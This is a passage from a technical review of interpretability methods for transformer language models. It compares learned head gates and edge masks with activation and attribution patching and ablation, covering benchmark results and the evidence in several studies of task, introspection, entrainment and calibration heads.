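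Learned masks switch off many heads at once, and the account seems incomplete in that case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits the repair after multiple ablations into released opposition, an active response from other components, and the final rescaling. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the active response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more heads ablated, it was at least twice as large as the released opposition.

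A trained gate reflects a head's value after other components have compensated for its removal. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Training will switch the head off if the penalty for keeping it outweighs that 0.2 drop. If the components that would have compensated are switched off first, the head may stay on.

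## How do learned selections compare with activation patching and ablation?

Training adjusts all the gates together, whereas activation patching and ablation usually change one component at a time. The results can differ sharply, as in the four-head model, where A and B can each do the task alone, C does harm and D is idle. If the run with every head off serves as the corrupted run, the scores are:

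| Head | Score gained when patched in alone | Score lost when ablated alone | Mask with a penalty on open gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| B | 1 | 0 | Remove |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | Remove |
| D | 0 | 0 | Remove |

Patching identifies both heads A and B, ablation identifies neither, and the mask keeps one of them. All three results are correct because patching tests whether a single head is sufficient, ablation tests whether a single head is necessary, and the mask finds one small set of heads that is sufficient.

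The methods also differ in what they require and in how they tend to go wrong:

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Matched prompts | One run per component | Misses components that only work together |
| Ablation, one at a time | Prompts and an output measure | One run per component | Misses components that have a backup |
| Attribution patching | Matched prompts, gradients | Two runs and one backward pass | Misjudges effects that don't follow a straight line |
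| Learned head gates | Correct answers, gradients | Hundreds of updates per fit, several fits | Selects one of several adequate sets |
| Learned masks over connections | Matched prompts, gradients | Longer training, much more memory | Selects one of several adequate sets |

Learned injection also needs examples labelled with correct answers. Park and colleagues found that 30 to 50 are generally enough for SITE, probably because it trains only one number per head.

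### Do gates find the heads that patching finds?

Nam and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They call patching causal mediation analysis, a general name for measuring indirect effects. They repeated the original head-by-head patching on six function-vector tasks, such as antonyms and English–French translation, using prompts with shuffled answers. They counted a head as mediating if its effect was more than three standard deviations above the average.

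They also used symbolic tasks, in which the model has to continue an abstract pattern, such as ABA or ABB, made of arbitrary words. Earlier patching studies had found three kinds of heads for these tasks. Some represent a word by its place in the pattern, some predict which symbol comes next, and some retrieve the word that the symbol stands for.

In both comparisons, the mediating heads had higher facilitation scores on average than the other heads, with $t = 8.52$ on the function-vector tasks and $t = 11.18$ on the symbolic ones. A $t$ value is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard error of that difference, and values this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

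In this test, each head's facilitation score was its maximum over 10 fits per function-vector task and 20 per symbolic task, because a head's role can vary between fits. Taking the maximum makes agreement easier: a head with a 25% chance of being selected in each fit has a 94% chance of being selected at least once in ten, so it will probably count as a match even though most fits don't select it.

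Taking the maximum raises the other heads' scores too, so it doesn't create a difference between the groups, but it can widen an existing one. If a single fit selects mediating heads 25% of the time and other heads 2% of the time, their chances of being selected at least once in ten independent fits are 94% and 18%. If the other heads' rate is already high, the maximum narrows the gap. Either way, the test doesn't measure how well one fit would agree with patching.

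Gating tends to mark the heads that patching singles out, but it also marks many others. The degrees of freedom in the two tests imply that patching singled out at most 24 of the model's 672 heads in the first comparison and 54 in the second (or that many head-task pairs). Nam and colleagues describe patching as precise but likely to miss heads, and gating as the reverse.

Some of the extra heads may not be errors. A head that helps find the opposite of "up" may behave much the same whether or not the example answers are shuffled. Patching would then miss it, but learned selection would keep its gate open because the model can't answer without it.

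### Runtimes

Speed is the clearest advantage of learning over exhaustive search. Park and colleagues timed several methods on a news-classification task with Llama 3.1 8B and a single GPU. With 1,000 test prompts, SITE took 22 minutes and function vectors took 270, including the time to answer the prompts. Answering them takes about 16 minutes without injection, so preparation took about 6 minutes for SITE and 254 for function vectors, which require patching heads one by one.

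MTV, which draws random sets of heads, took 42 minutes, though Park and colleagues attribute part of that time to an inefficient loop in its published code.

For attribution, the advantage is smaller than these totals suggest. SITE's time is for one fit, but finding which heads recur across fits requires several, and ten would take up to an hour. SITE also needs a new fit for each task, whereas the original function-vector ranking averages over tasks and can be used for all of them.

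### Masks over connections

A gate scales what every later component receives from a head. But a head may matter only because one later head uses its output. To detect this, researchers put masks on edges, the connections between components.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train such a mask. In an ordinary transformer, all components at a given depth receive the same running sum, so there is no separate connection to switch off. Edge Pruning therefore keeps a list of all earlier outputs and assembles a separate input for each component $i$:

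$$x_i = \sum_{j<i}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big).$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ in the masked model, and $\tilde y_j$ is the same component's output in a run on a corrupted prompt. The token's starting vector is $y_0$. The mask value $z_{ji}$ is 1 if the edge from $j$ to $i$ is intact and 0 if the corrupted output has replaced it. This is the same kind of blend as in SITE, except that each receiving component has its own coefficient and the replacement comes from a corrupted prompt.

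The loss is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the masked model's, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. Training therefore doesn't require correct answers, and a mask that reproduces the model's mistakes gets a lower loss than one that corrects them. However, Edge Pruning requires matched prompts, which head gating was designed to avoid.

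The mask values follow the hard concrete distribution. The researcher sets a target for the share of edges to remove, and training adjusts the strength of the penalty to push the mask towards that target. A second mask switches off whole components. Without it, training had difficulty removing enough edges.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, with 30 sentence templates. They compared it with attribution patching applied to edges and with ACDC, a search that goes through the edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. At the same circuit size, about 3.4% of all edges, the results were:

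| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so the other two methods' circuits did worse than guessing. Edge Pruning's running time barely depends on the number of examples because it uses a fixed number of updates. With few examples, attribution patching is over 100 times faster, but its circuit is useless at this size.

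Edge Pruning also exactly recovered the circuits of two small transformers that Bhaskar and colleagues had compiled from known programs. One program reverses a list, and the other computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are a given letter. These models have only two or three layers, so recovering their circuits is an easier test than finding a circuit in a trained language model.

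Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 GPUs to find circuits in CodeLlama 13B, which has 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". With written instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the full model. However, the circuit and the model gave different answers on one expression in ten, so the circuit must have been right on some expressions that the model got wrong. A second circuit, found with worked examples in the prompt, had 1,464 edges, 653 of which were also in the first. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses much the same mechanism for both prompt formats.

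### Uniform gradient sampling and optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a different way to train edge masks. In uniform gradient sampling, each edge has a probability $\theta$ of belonging to the circuit. With $w = \theta(1-\theta)$, the method draws the edge's coefficient $\alpha$ at each update as follows:

- with probability $w$, a random number between 0 and 1
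- with probability $\theta - w/2$, exactly 1
- with probability $1-\theta-w/2$, exactly 0

At $\theta = 0.5$, an edge is fully on in 37.5% of draws, fully off in 37.5% and in between in the other 25%. Only the in-between draws provide a gradient for $\theta$. This is enough because the average slope of the loss between 0 and 1 equals the total change from off to on:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha = \mathcal{L}(\alpha=1)-\mathcal{L}(\alpha=0).$$

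Each update therefore estimates the effect of removing the edge entirely while the other edges are randomly set according to their own probabilities. An edge can get credit in draws where its backup is off, which it would never get if every other edge stayed on. On the John-and-Mary task, this method found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22, about half that of the best ACDC circuit of similar size.

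Li and Janson also ask what should replace a removed component. An ablation can do damage in two ways, deletion and spoofing, and only the damage from deletion shows what the component contributes. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing inserts a value that causes errors in later components, because it resembles the value for another prompt or conflicts with what other components supply.

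Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)\big].$$

$M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, and $M_a(x)$ is its prediction when the component always outputs $a$. Gradient descent finds the constant $a$ that does the least damage on average, usually starting from the component's average output. Zero, mean and resample ablation also insert values that don't depend on the current prompt, so on average they do at least as much damage as the best constant. Li and Janson attribute any additional damage to spoofing.

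The additional damage is large. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. This matters for causal head gating because a closed gate is a zero ablation. If later layers depend on a fixed output from some head, its gate may stay open only because zero is a bad substitute for that output. The head will then count as facilitating even though it carries no information about the prompt.

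Optimal ablation needs no corrupted prompts, but it trains constants that each add a fixed vector to what later components receive. With 1,000 edges kept, circuits had a 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under ablation with corrupted activations. Li and Janson conclude that small circuits account for more of the behaviour than researchers had thought. But some of the improvement could come from the constants, which may help with the task the way a trained injected vector does.

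Li and Janson's comparison with a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand is harder to explain in this way. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit's. Under the other kinds of ablation, even smaller optimised circuits had losses 84% to 85% lower. Either researchers who had studied the model closely missed most of the important edges, or the usual ablations exaggerate the damage from removing unimportant ones. Li and Janson favour the second explanation.

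### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each of these methods did well in its developers' own tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks, models and prompt pairs. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, they define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Ablation here means inserting activations from the corrupted prompt. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible, because a circuit can leave out components that harm performance.

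Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark measures $f$ for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A method can get a high CPR by finding only helpful edges, but a low CMD requires a circuit that behaves like the model, including its weaknesses.

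Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to do the John-and-Mary task with a specified circuit, so that they could check the rankings against a known answer. They scored each ranking on this model by its AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing averages 0.5.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, John and Mary, CMD | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, John and Mary, CMD | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice, CMD |
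|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG refines attribution patching by averaging the gradient over several steps, a technique called integrated gradients. One variant takes these steps in the model's input, and the other takes them in its activations, layer by layer.

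Exact edge patching measures the effects that attribution patching only estimates. It has the best score on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, does far worse than the approximations on Qwen and scores below random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each edge separately, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many edges together.

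These reasons don't fully explain an AUROC of 0.28. Noise or undetected backups should pull the score towards 0.5, not below it, and reversing the ranking would give 0.72. The ranking may use signed effects, which would place circuit edges with negative effects below every idle edge. The result comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence about which method is best in general, but it is a good reason not to treat exact patching as the ground truth for judging other methods.

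Averaged over the eleven pairs of model and task, attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), using steps in the input, has a CMD of 0.07, barely better than the 0.08 of plain attribution patching. Its CPR is much better, at 1.56 against 0.93. The usual explanation is that gradients at several points describe a curved response better than a single gradient does.

The four-head model suggests another reason. With every head on, the gradient for A is zero because B already has the same effect. Integrated gradients scale all the heads up together, and raising A improves the score only until they are halfway up. The average gradient is therefore 0.5 for both A and B, which ranks them above the idle head. The method thus partly accounts for joint effects without training a mask.

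Uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask over edges, matches the best methods on the John-and-Mary task but not on the multiple-choice questions. There are only 260 of these questions, which may be too few to fit a mask over so many edges. The benchmark also requires a ranking that works at many circuit sizes, but a mask is trained for one balance between size and accuracy. Once most of the mask's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the order of the edges within each group probably means little. On larger models, the method ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

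**Node-level circuits.** Node attribution patching scores neurons, the individual numbers in a component's output, rather than edges. The benchmark counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges, and a neuron as a corresponding fraction of them. Including a component that matters for only one connection therefore adds hundreds of edges to the circuit's measured size, which partly explains the method's poor scores. A list of heads from causal head gating would be penalized in the same way, although the benchmark didn't test that method.

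The scoring also gives little weight to small circuits. Because the area is measured over the share of edges kept, circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges determine only 5% of the score, while those with 50% to 100% determine half of it. This helps explain why attribution patching does well on the benchmark but failed in Bhaskar and colleagues' test, which used circuits with 3.4% of the edges. That test also compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while the benchmark uses only the difference between two logits. Bhaskar and colleagues' result is more relevant to a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to study.

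### Combining attribution with learning

The benchmark became the basis of a competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop, where three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team resampled the data and removed edges whose scores had an unstable sign. This produced some of the lowest CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

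Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combine attribution with Edge Pruning. They rank the edges with EAP-IG and convert the ranks into starting values for the mask, so that training begins from a plausible circuit. After 1,000 updates, they average the resulting scores with those from three kinds of attribution patching. They take each edge's sign from either the original attribution or the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask, because mask values have no sign.

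On the three pairs of model and task that they entered, this hybrid averaged a CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG alone. The average CMD was 0.03 for both. The hybrid is therefore better than EAP-IG alone at finding edges that make the model perform well, but no better at reproducing what the model does. A CPR of 1.83 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' logit differences are almost twice the full model's, which is odd for circuits meant to explain the full model.

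Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the score. They didn't compare runtimes, so a small gain may have required far more computation.

### Correcting attribution patching

Another approach is to keep the fast estimate and find out where it fails. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect of changing an activation by $\delta$ as

$$\Delta = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

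where $M$ is the output measure and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching uses only the first term. The second costs one more backward pass. If the first term is 2 and the second is −1.5, the corrected estimate is 0.5. Zhang and Wang use the size of the second term relative to the first, here 0.75, as a warning sign, and they correct only the components for which it is high.

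They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's curvature alone gave errors of over 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

For large changes, they split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the same model.

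Zhang and Wang measure error against exact patching of one component at a time, and report that their correction also recovers more of the known heads in two standard circuits. But a perfect correction would only reproduce exact patching, so ablating A or B alone would still have no effect. To capture the effect of changing two components together, the estimate needs another term, $\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, for every pair. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so that is over 500,000 terms, and groups of three or more heads would need more.

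## What have learned selections found, and how were the findings tested?

Researchers have used learned selections to look for heads that serve one task but not another, and for small sets of heads behind unwanted behaviour such as copying from the prompt. A selection nearly always has the effect it was fitted to produce, so observing that effect is weak evidence. More informative tests compare the selection with other sets of heads, try it on tasks left out of the fitting, or combine it with interventions that the loss didn't cover.

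### Do similar tasks use the same heads?

Park and colleagues tested SITE, their injection method, in Llama 3.1 8B by patching only the half of the heads it had selected. This raised accuracy on the 57 short tasks from 9.9% to 88.9%, while patching only the other half lowered it to 3.7%. On MMLU-Pro's exam questions, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 37.8% with the selected heads and fell to 7.5% with the others.

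The halves are about equal in size, so the number of patched heads can't explain the difference. But training lowers the coefficient of a head whose embedding makes the right answer less likely, so harmful replacements are concentrated in the rejected half. A random half would mix selected and rejected heads and probably score between the two halves. The comparison doesn't include a random half, so the 85-point gap overstates how much better the selection is than an arbitrary one.

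A second experiment isolates the choice of heads. Park and colleagues took the query and the task embeddings from one task and the list of heads from another, so that only the places of injection changed. For each task they examined, they tried the lists from all 57. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task | Own list | List from a similar task | List from an opposite or unrelated task |
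|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 81.2 | 80.7 (English to German) | 34.0 (musician's instrument) |
| English to German | 68.2 | 71.4 (English to French) | 23.6 (previous item in a sequence) |
| Only adjective among five words | 94.3 | 96.7 (among three words) | 4.8 (only verb) |
| Alphabetically first of five words | 84.8 | 42.4 (of three words) | 5.7 (alphabetically last) |
| Alphabetically last of five words | 39.0 | 31.4 (of three words) | 0.0 (alphabetically first) |

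The translation tasks can evidently use each other's lists. The lists don't have to be nearly identical for that, since even two random halves of 1,024 heads have about 256 heads in common. The French list's better result on German may be luck, because the best of 57 lists will sometimes beat a task's own list by chance.

Picking one of the five words at random would be right 20% of the time, so a score of 0.0% means the model either consistently picks a wrong one or doesn't answer with any of the five. Perhaps the choice of heads steers the model towards the alphabetically first word, even though every injected activation came from prompts about the last one. In that case the list of heads would carry part of the task and not just its location. Counting how often the model answered with the alphabetically first word would settle this. The adjective task gives less reason to suspect this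 effect, because the heads selected for English–French translation did about as badly there (5.7%) as those selected for the opposite task.

Finding the alphabetically first of three words is the same task with a shorter list, yet using the selection learned for three words halves the accuracy on five. Either the selection depends on details of the prompt, or two training runs end with different heads even when the task is the same. Swapping in a second selection, trained on the same task with another seed, would show how much accuracy is lost when the task doesn't change. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of any loss in the table comes from the difference between tasks.

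### Do examples and instructions use different heads?

To separate the heads that work out which task a prompt sets from those that carry it out, Nam and colleagues wrote each task in two versions with the same answers. One version has ten worked examples. The other has a written instruction, such as a request for the word with the opposite meaning, and a single example. They then fitted one mask to keep the model's ability on one version, $\mathcal{D}_R$, and remove it on the other, $\mathcal{D}_F$:

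$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = \mathcal{L}(G;\mathcal{D}_R) - \mathcal{L}(G;\mathcal{D}_F).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual gating loss, so with the best mask the model predicts the retained answers well and the forgotten ones badly. In the printed formula, both terms contain the same penalty on the gates, and the penalties cancel. Nam and colleagues specify a penalty that closes gates, so their code presumably applies it only once.

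The experiment used six tasks and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Each mask was fitted on five tasks and tested on the sixth. This is a good control because a mask that only blocked particular words or answers would not be expected to affect a new task.

The masks did carry over. When a mask removed the use of examples, accuracy from examples on the held-out task dropped to zero, while accuracy from instructions usually stayed well above it. The opposite mask broadly had the opposite effect. For turning singular nouns into plurals, the results were:

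- With the mask that keeps examples, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% on example prompts and from 98% to 0% on instruction prompts.
- With the mask that keeps instructions, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% on example prompts and from 98% to 21% on instruction prompts.

The first mask separates the two abilities almost perfectly, but the second destroys most of what it should keep. Only two of the six tasks, English–French translation and the past tense, held up in both directions. Capitalisation and plurals held up only with examples, country capitals only with instructions, and antonyms in neither direction.

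Nam and colleagues suggest that where separation fails, the heads that carry out the task may overlap with those that identify it. The loss could also be the cause. Its subtracted term keeps favoring masks that make the forgotten answers less likely, even after accuracy on them has reached zero, so training may sacrifice some of the retained ability for further forgetting. Training with a loss that ignores forgetting beyond that point could show which explanation is right.

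When the separation succeeds, it is consistent with the earlier finding that instructions and examples engage mostly different function-vector heads. But the instruction and example versions also differ in length and layout, so a head that processes long lists of questions and answers would look like a head for learning from examples. One could test this with a prompt that contains an instruction followed by ten examples with shuffled answers. If the mask that removes the use of examples also ruined performance on this prompt, it would probably be removing heads that process the layout.

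### Which heads affect whether a model reports an injected signal?

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, investigated how models report changes to their own activations. Their prompt lists ten labelled words and explains that a researcher may have altered the hidden state at one of them. They add a vector for some concept at one word in injected runs and add nothing in clean runs. The text is the same in both, and the model has to answer with the label of the affected word or "none".

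The tests covered instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with digits, letters or number words as labels, in normal and shuffled order. On average over these six settings, Qwen named the right word in 54% of injected runs, Llama in 44% and Gemma in 66%. With digits as labels, injecting random vectors of the same size gave the right word in at most 7% of runs, so a large disturbance alone is not enough to produce the result.

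Zou and colleagues trained two masks over heads in the middle layers to find heads that affect whether the model names any word. The first mask chooses heads whose last-token outputs they copy from the injected run into the clean run, and its loss rewards answers that name a word. The second chooses heads whose outputs they copy from the clean run into the injected run, and its loss rewards the answer "none". At every update, the 32 heads with the highest scores are on and the rest are off, and a straight-through estimator supplies the gradient. They call the 32 heads gate heads, which make up 2.8% to 4.2% of all heads, depending on the model.

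The masks worked on test data with new concepts and new words. These are the percentages of runs in which the model named a word, right or wrong:

| Model | Clean run | Clean run, 32 heads from injected run | Injected run | Injected run, 32 heads from clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 10.6 | 41.8 | 62.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 69.3 | 74.7 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 19.3 |

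Copying the heads from the injected run into the clean run produces 60% to 86% of the difference between the two runs, and copying them from the clean run into the injected run removes 85% to 94% of it. Zou and colleagues trained the masks with ordered digits only, so the other five settings test whether the heads depend on particular labels. The effect went in the expected direction in every setting and model.

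Zou and colleagues also compared the masks with ten random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. This is a more demanding control than drawing from the whole model. The search covered only 128 heads in Llama and Gemma, so a random set contains about eight of the selected heads. The learned masks had larger effects than the random sets, but some of that advantage may be luck, because the same comparison, run on validation data, was used to choose the mask size. Of the sizes tried, 32 heads was the smallest at which the masks had larger effects than random sets in both directions in all three models. The test results compare the masks only with unpatched runs.

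The two masks for each model share 16 to 18 of their 32 heads, whereas chance would give 5 to 8. That overlap supports the selection, since the masks came from separate training runs with opposite aims. But nearly half the heads in each mask are missing from the other, so "gate heads" refers to two different sets in each model.

Zou and colleagues also combined the masks with patching. By patching heads one at a time, they found one or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, that affect which word the model names. When they set the gate heads to their clean values but supplied the router heads' outputs from an injected run, the model still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of runs, compared with 24% to 38% of unmodified injected runs. The gate heads can therefore suppress a report even when information about the position is available.

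In another test, Zou and colleagues started from a clean run and inserted the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at a different word. The model named the word from the router heads' injection in 38% to 40% of runs and the word from the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%. This division of roles results partly from the search. The loss for the gate heads rewarded naming any word at all, and during that training they fixed the router heads' attention on the right position, so the search did little to favor gate heads that distinguish between positions.

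It is less clear that the gate heads respond specifically to injections. A loss that compares the ten labels with "none" also favours heads that push any answer away from "none". Copying these heads' outputs into an ordinary multiple-choice question with a "none" option would help distinguish the two explanations.

The result also depends on which concepts the researchers inject. For each model, Zou and colleagues narrowed a large vocabulary to 3,000 words and kept the 300 that the model located best. With ordered digits, Qwen found the right position in 48.3% of runs with kept concepts and 1.7% of runs with concepts from the bottom of the 3,000. The injected vectors were also three to six times as large as the hidden states they altered. So the 32 heads help explain how these models respond to certain strong signals, but showing a general ability to notice internal changes would require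 evidence from a broader sample.

### Which heads make a model repeat its context?

Niu, Yuan and colleagues, in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), searched Llama 3.1 8B for the heads behind contextual entrainment, the tendency to repeat irrelevant text from the prompt. For each kind of task, they trained an on/off mask over the heads, with a loss that penalizes both entrainment and the number of heads switched off. After up to 500 passes through the data, they kept the mask with the best effect and the fewest heads switched off. They then tested it on examples they had not used to train or choose it. Switching off a small set of heads reduced the tendency to repeat single tokens.

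Liu and Chu extended the search from tokens to sentences and from one model to six. In a typical prompt, "Paris is part of France." comes before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" Their loss penalizes each head switched off and has two other terms. One lowers the probability of the context sentence relative to the answer the model gives without context, and the other keeps the masked model's predictions on the bare question close to the original model's.

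Averaged over the six models, the results for their 16 separate masks and for the shared set, the heads that at least half of those masks switch off, were:

| Heads switched off | Entrainment (rise in log-probability per token) | Accuracy, bare question | Accuracy with context sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random set, same size as shared set | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
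| Mask for that kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared set | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

Removing random sets of 2% to 4% of heads lowers accuracy somewhat without reducing entrainment, so removing the shared set does more than damage the model. But the random sets match the shared set only in size. If the shared heads cluster in certain layers, random heads from those layers would be a fairer comparison. The masks for single kinds of fact have the largest effect, but there are no random sets of the same size to compare them with.

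That effect also goes too far. In four of the six models, average entrainment with these masks is below zero, which means that putting the sentence in the prompt makes the model less likely to produce it. If the masks simply removed a copying mechanism, entrainment should fall to about zero. The loss may explain the overshoot. Its first part is

$$\log(1+e^{x}), \qquad \text{with slope } \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

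where $x$ is the context sentence's log-probability per token minus that of the model's own answer. Liu and Chu state that training stops adjusting the mask once the model prefers its own answer. However, the slope is still 0.5 when the two are equally likely, and 0.12 when the model's own answer is ahead by 2. Training therefore continues to push the context sentence down after the model has stopped preferring it.

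Accuracy is a check on whether entrainment causes the wrong answers. The context sentence lowered the unmodified models' accuracy by 16.8 points on average. With the shared heads off, the difference between questions with and without context was 10.7 points, about a third smaller, while entrainment fell by nearly half. The base version of Gemma 2 9B was a clear exception. Its entrainment also fell by almost half, from 2.42 to 1.26, but its accuracy with context rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%. Its accuracy on bare questions fell by 8.7 points, compared with 4.6 points when random heads were turned off. In that model, either most of the errors have another cause or the remaining entrainment is enough to produce them.

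Liu and Chu conclude that the shared heads are general across kinds of fact, but each of the 16 kinds in the test also contributed a mask to the selection. The evidence would be stronger if they had left some kinds out when forming the shared set, as Nam and colleagues did with their sixth task.

### Do particular heads cause confident errors?

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues apply causal head gating to a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. They sort the model's answers into four classes by whether each is right and whether the model gives it a probability of at least 0.5. They fit gates for each class, using the model's own answers as the target. A facilitating head for confident errors therefore helps the model produce the wrong answer it originally gave.

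The CoCHI method collects these heads and others that don't seem necessary for confident correct answers. It ranks the candidates and switches off only the top few, typically six to eight. The selection uses fewer than 50 questions. The same mask then applies to every new question, so using it doesn't require knowing in advance which answers will be wrong.

The main measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 0.049 with CoCHI and 0.057 with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. Across the three models tested, CoCHI's error was lower than temperature scaling's by 0.005 to 0.008 on MMLU and by 0.018 to 0.022 on medical exam questions. The differences on MMLU are smaller than the reported variation between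 runs.

Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer is most probable, so the unmodified model has the same accuracy, 60.1% for Llama on MMLU. CoCHI scored 61.2%, but this varied by ±6.3 points. The mask therefore preserves accuracy on average, but there is no clear evidence that it corrects wrong answers.

The ablation experiments are evidence against the idea that the method has found the heads behind confident errors. When Ren and colleagues switched off only the facilitating heads for those errors, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Switching off a random set of heads gave 21.1%. Calibration error rose to 0.47 with the selected heads off and to 0.43 with the random heads off. If the selected heads mainly produced overconfident mistakes, removing them should have reduced those mistakes and left most correct answers intact.

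This failure is understandable, because a model needs many of the same heads for right and wrong answers. In both cases it has to read the question, compare the options and produce a letter. Gates fitted to confident errors alone will keep all these heads open. A contrastive loss like the one Nam and colleagues used could instead select heads that the model needs for its confident errors but not for its confident correct answers.

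Another ablation removed heads labelled as interfering with confident correct answers, and accuracy fell to 42.7%. Under the original definition, removing interfering heads should improve performance, but the paper swaps the labels for interfering and irrelevant heads, so the result makes more sense. Most of the removed heads were probably ones the model could do without individually, or in the particular combination the fit found, but not all at once.

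CoCHI's final mask may avoid such damage mainly because it is small. CoCHI ranks each head by the larger of its two gate values. This value is close to 1 both for heads that the errors depend on and for idle heads, whose gates open under one of the two penalties. The top six to eight heads could therefore include several that hardly matter.

A random set of the same small size, six to eight heads, would be the natural comparison. The published random set probably matches the larger masks instead, because removing eight random heads out of 1,024 is unlikely to reduce a model to guessing. Liu and Chu's random sets removed 2% to 4% of heads, which would be at least 20 in a model of this size, and lowered accuracy by about four points on average. Without that comparison, CoCHI's improvement could come from any slight disturbance that makes the model less confident.

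## Can a learned mask create an ability instead of locating one?

Comparing a selection with random sets of heads shows whether the choice of heads matters, but not whether the chosen heads do the same thing in the full model as in the masked one. Suppose that after a man's name, one head adds 3 to the logit of "is" and another subtracts 3. In the full model, the two cancel. If the mask removes the second head, the model starts to put "is" after men's names. This behaviour is new, even though no weight has changed. If it lowers the loss, an optimiser will find the mask that produces it.

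Choosing what to remove is therefore a kind of training. Researchers have tested how far it can go by trying it on untrained networks.

### Masks on random networks

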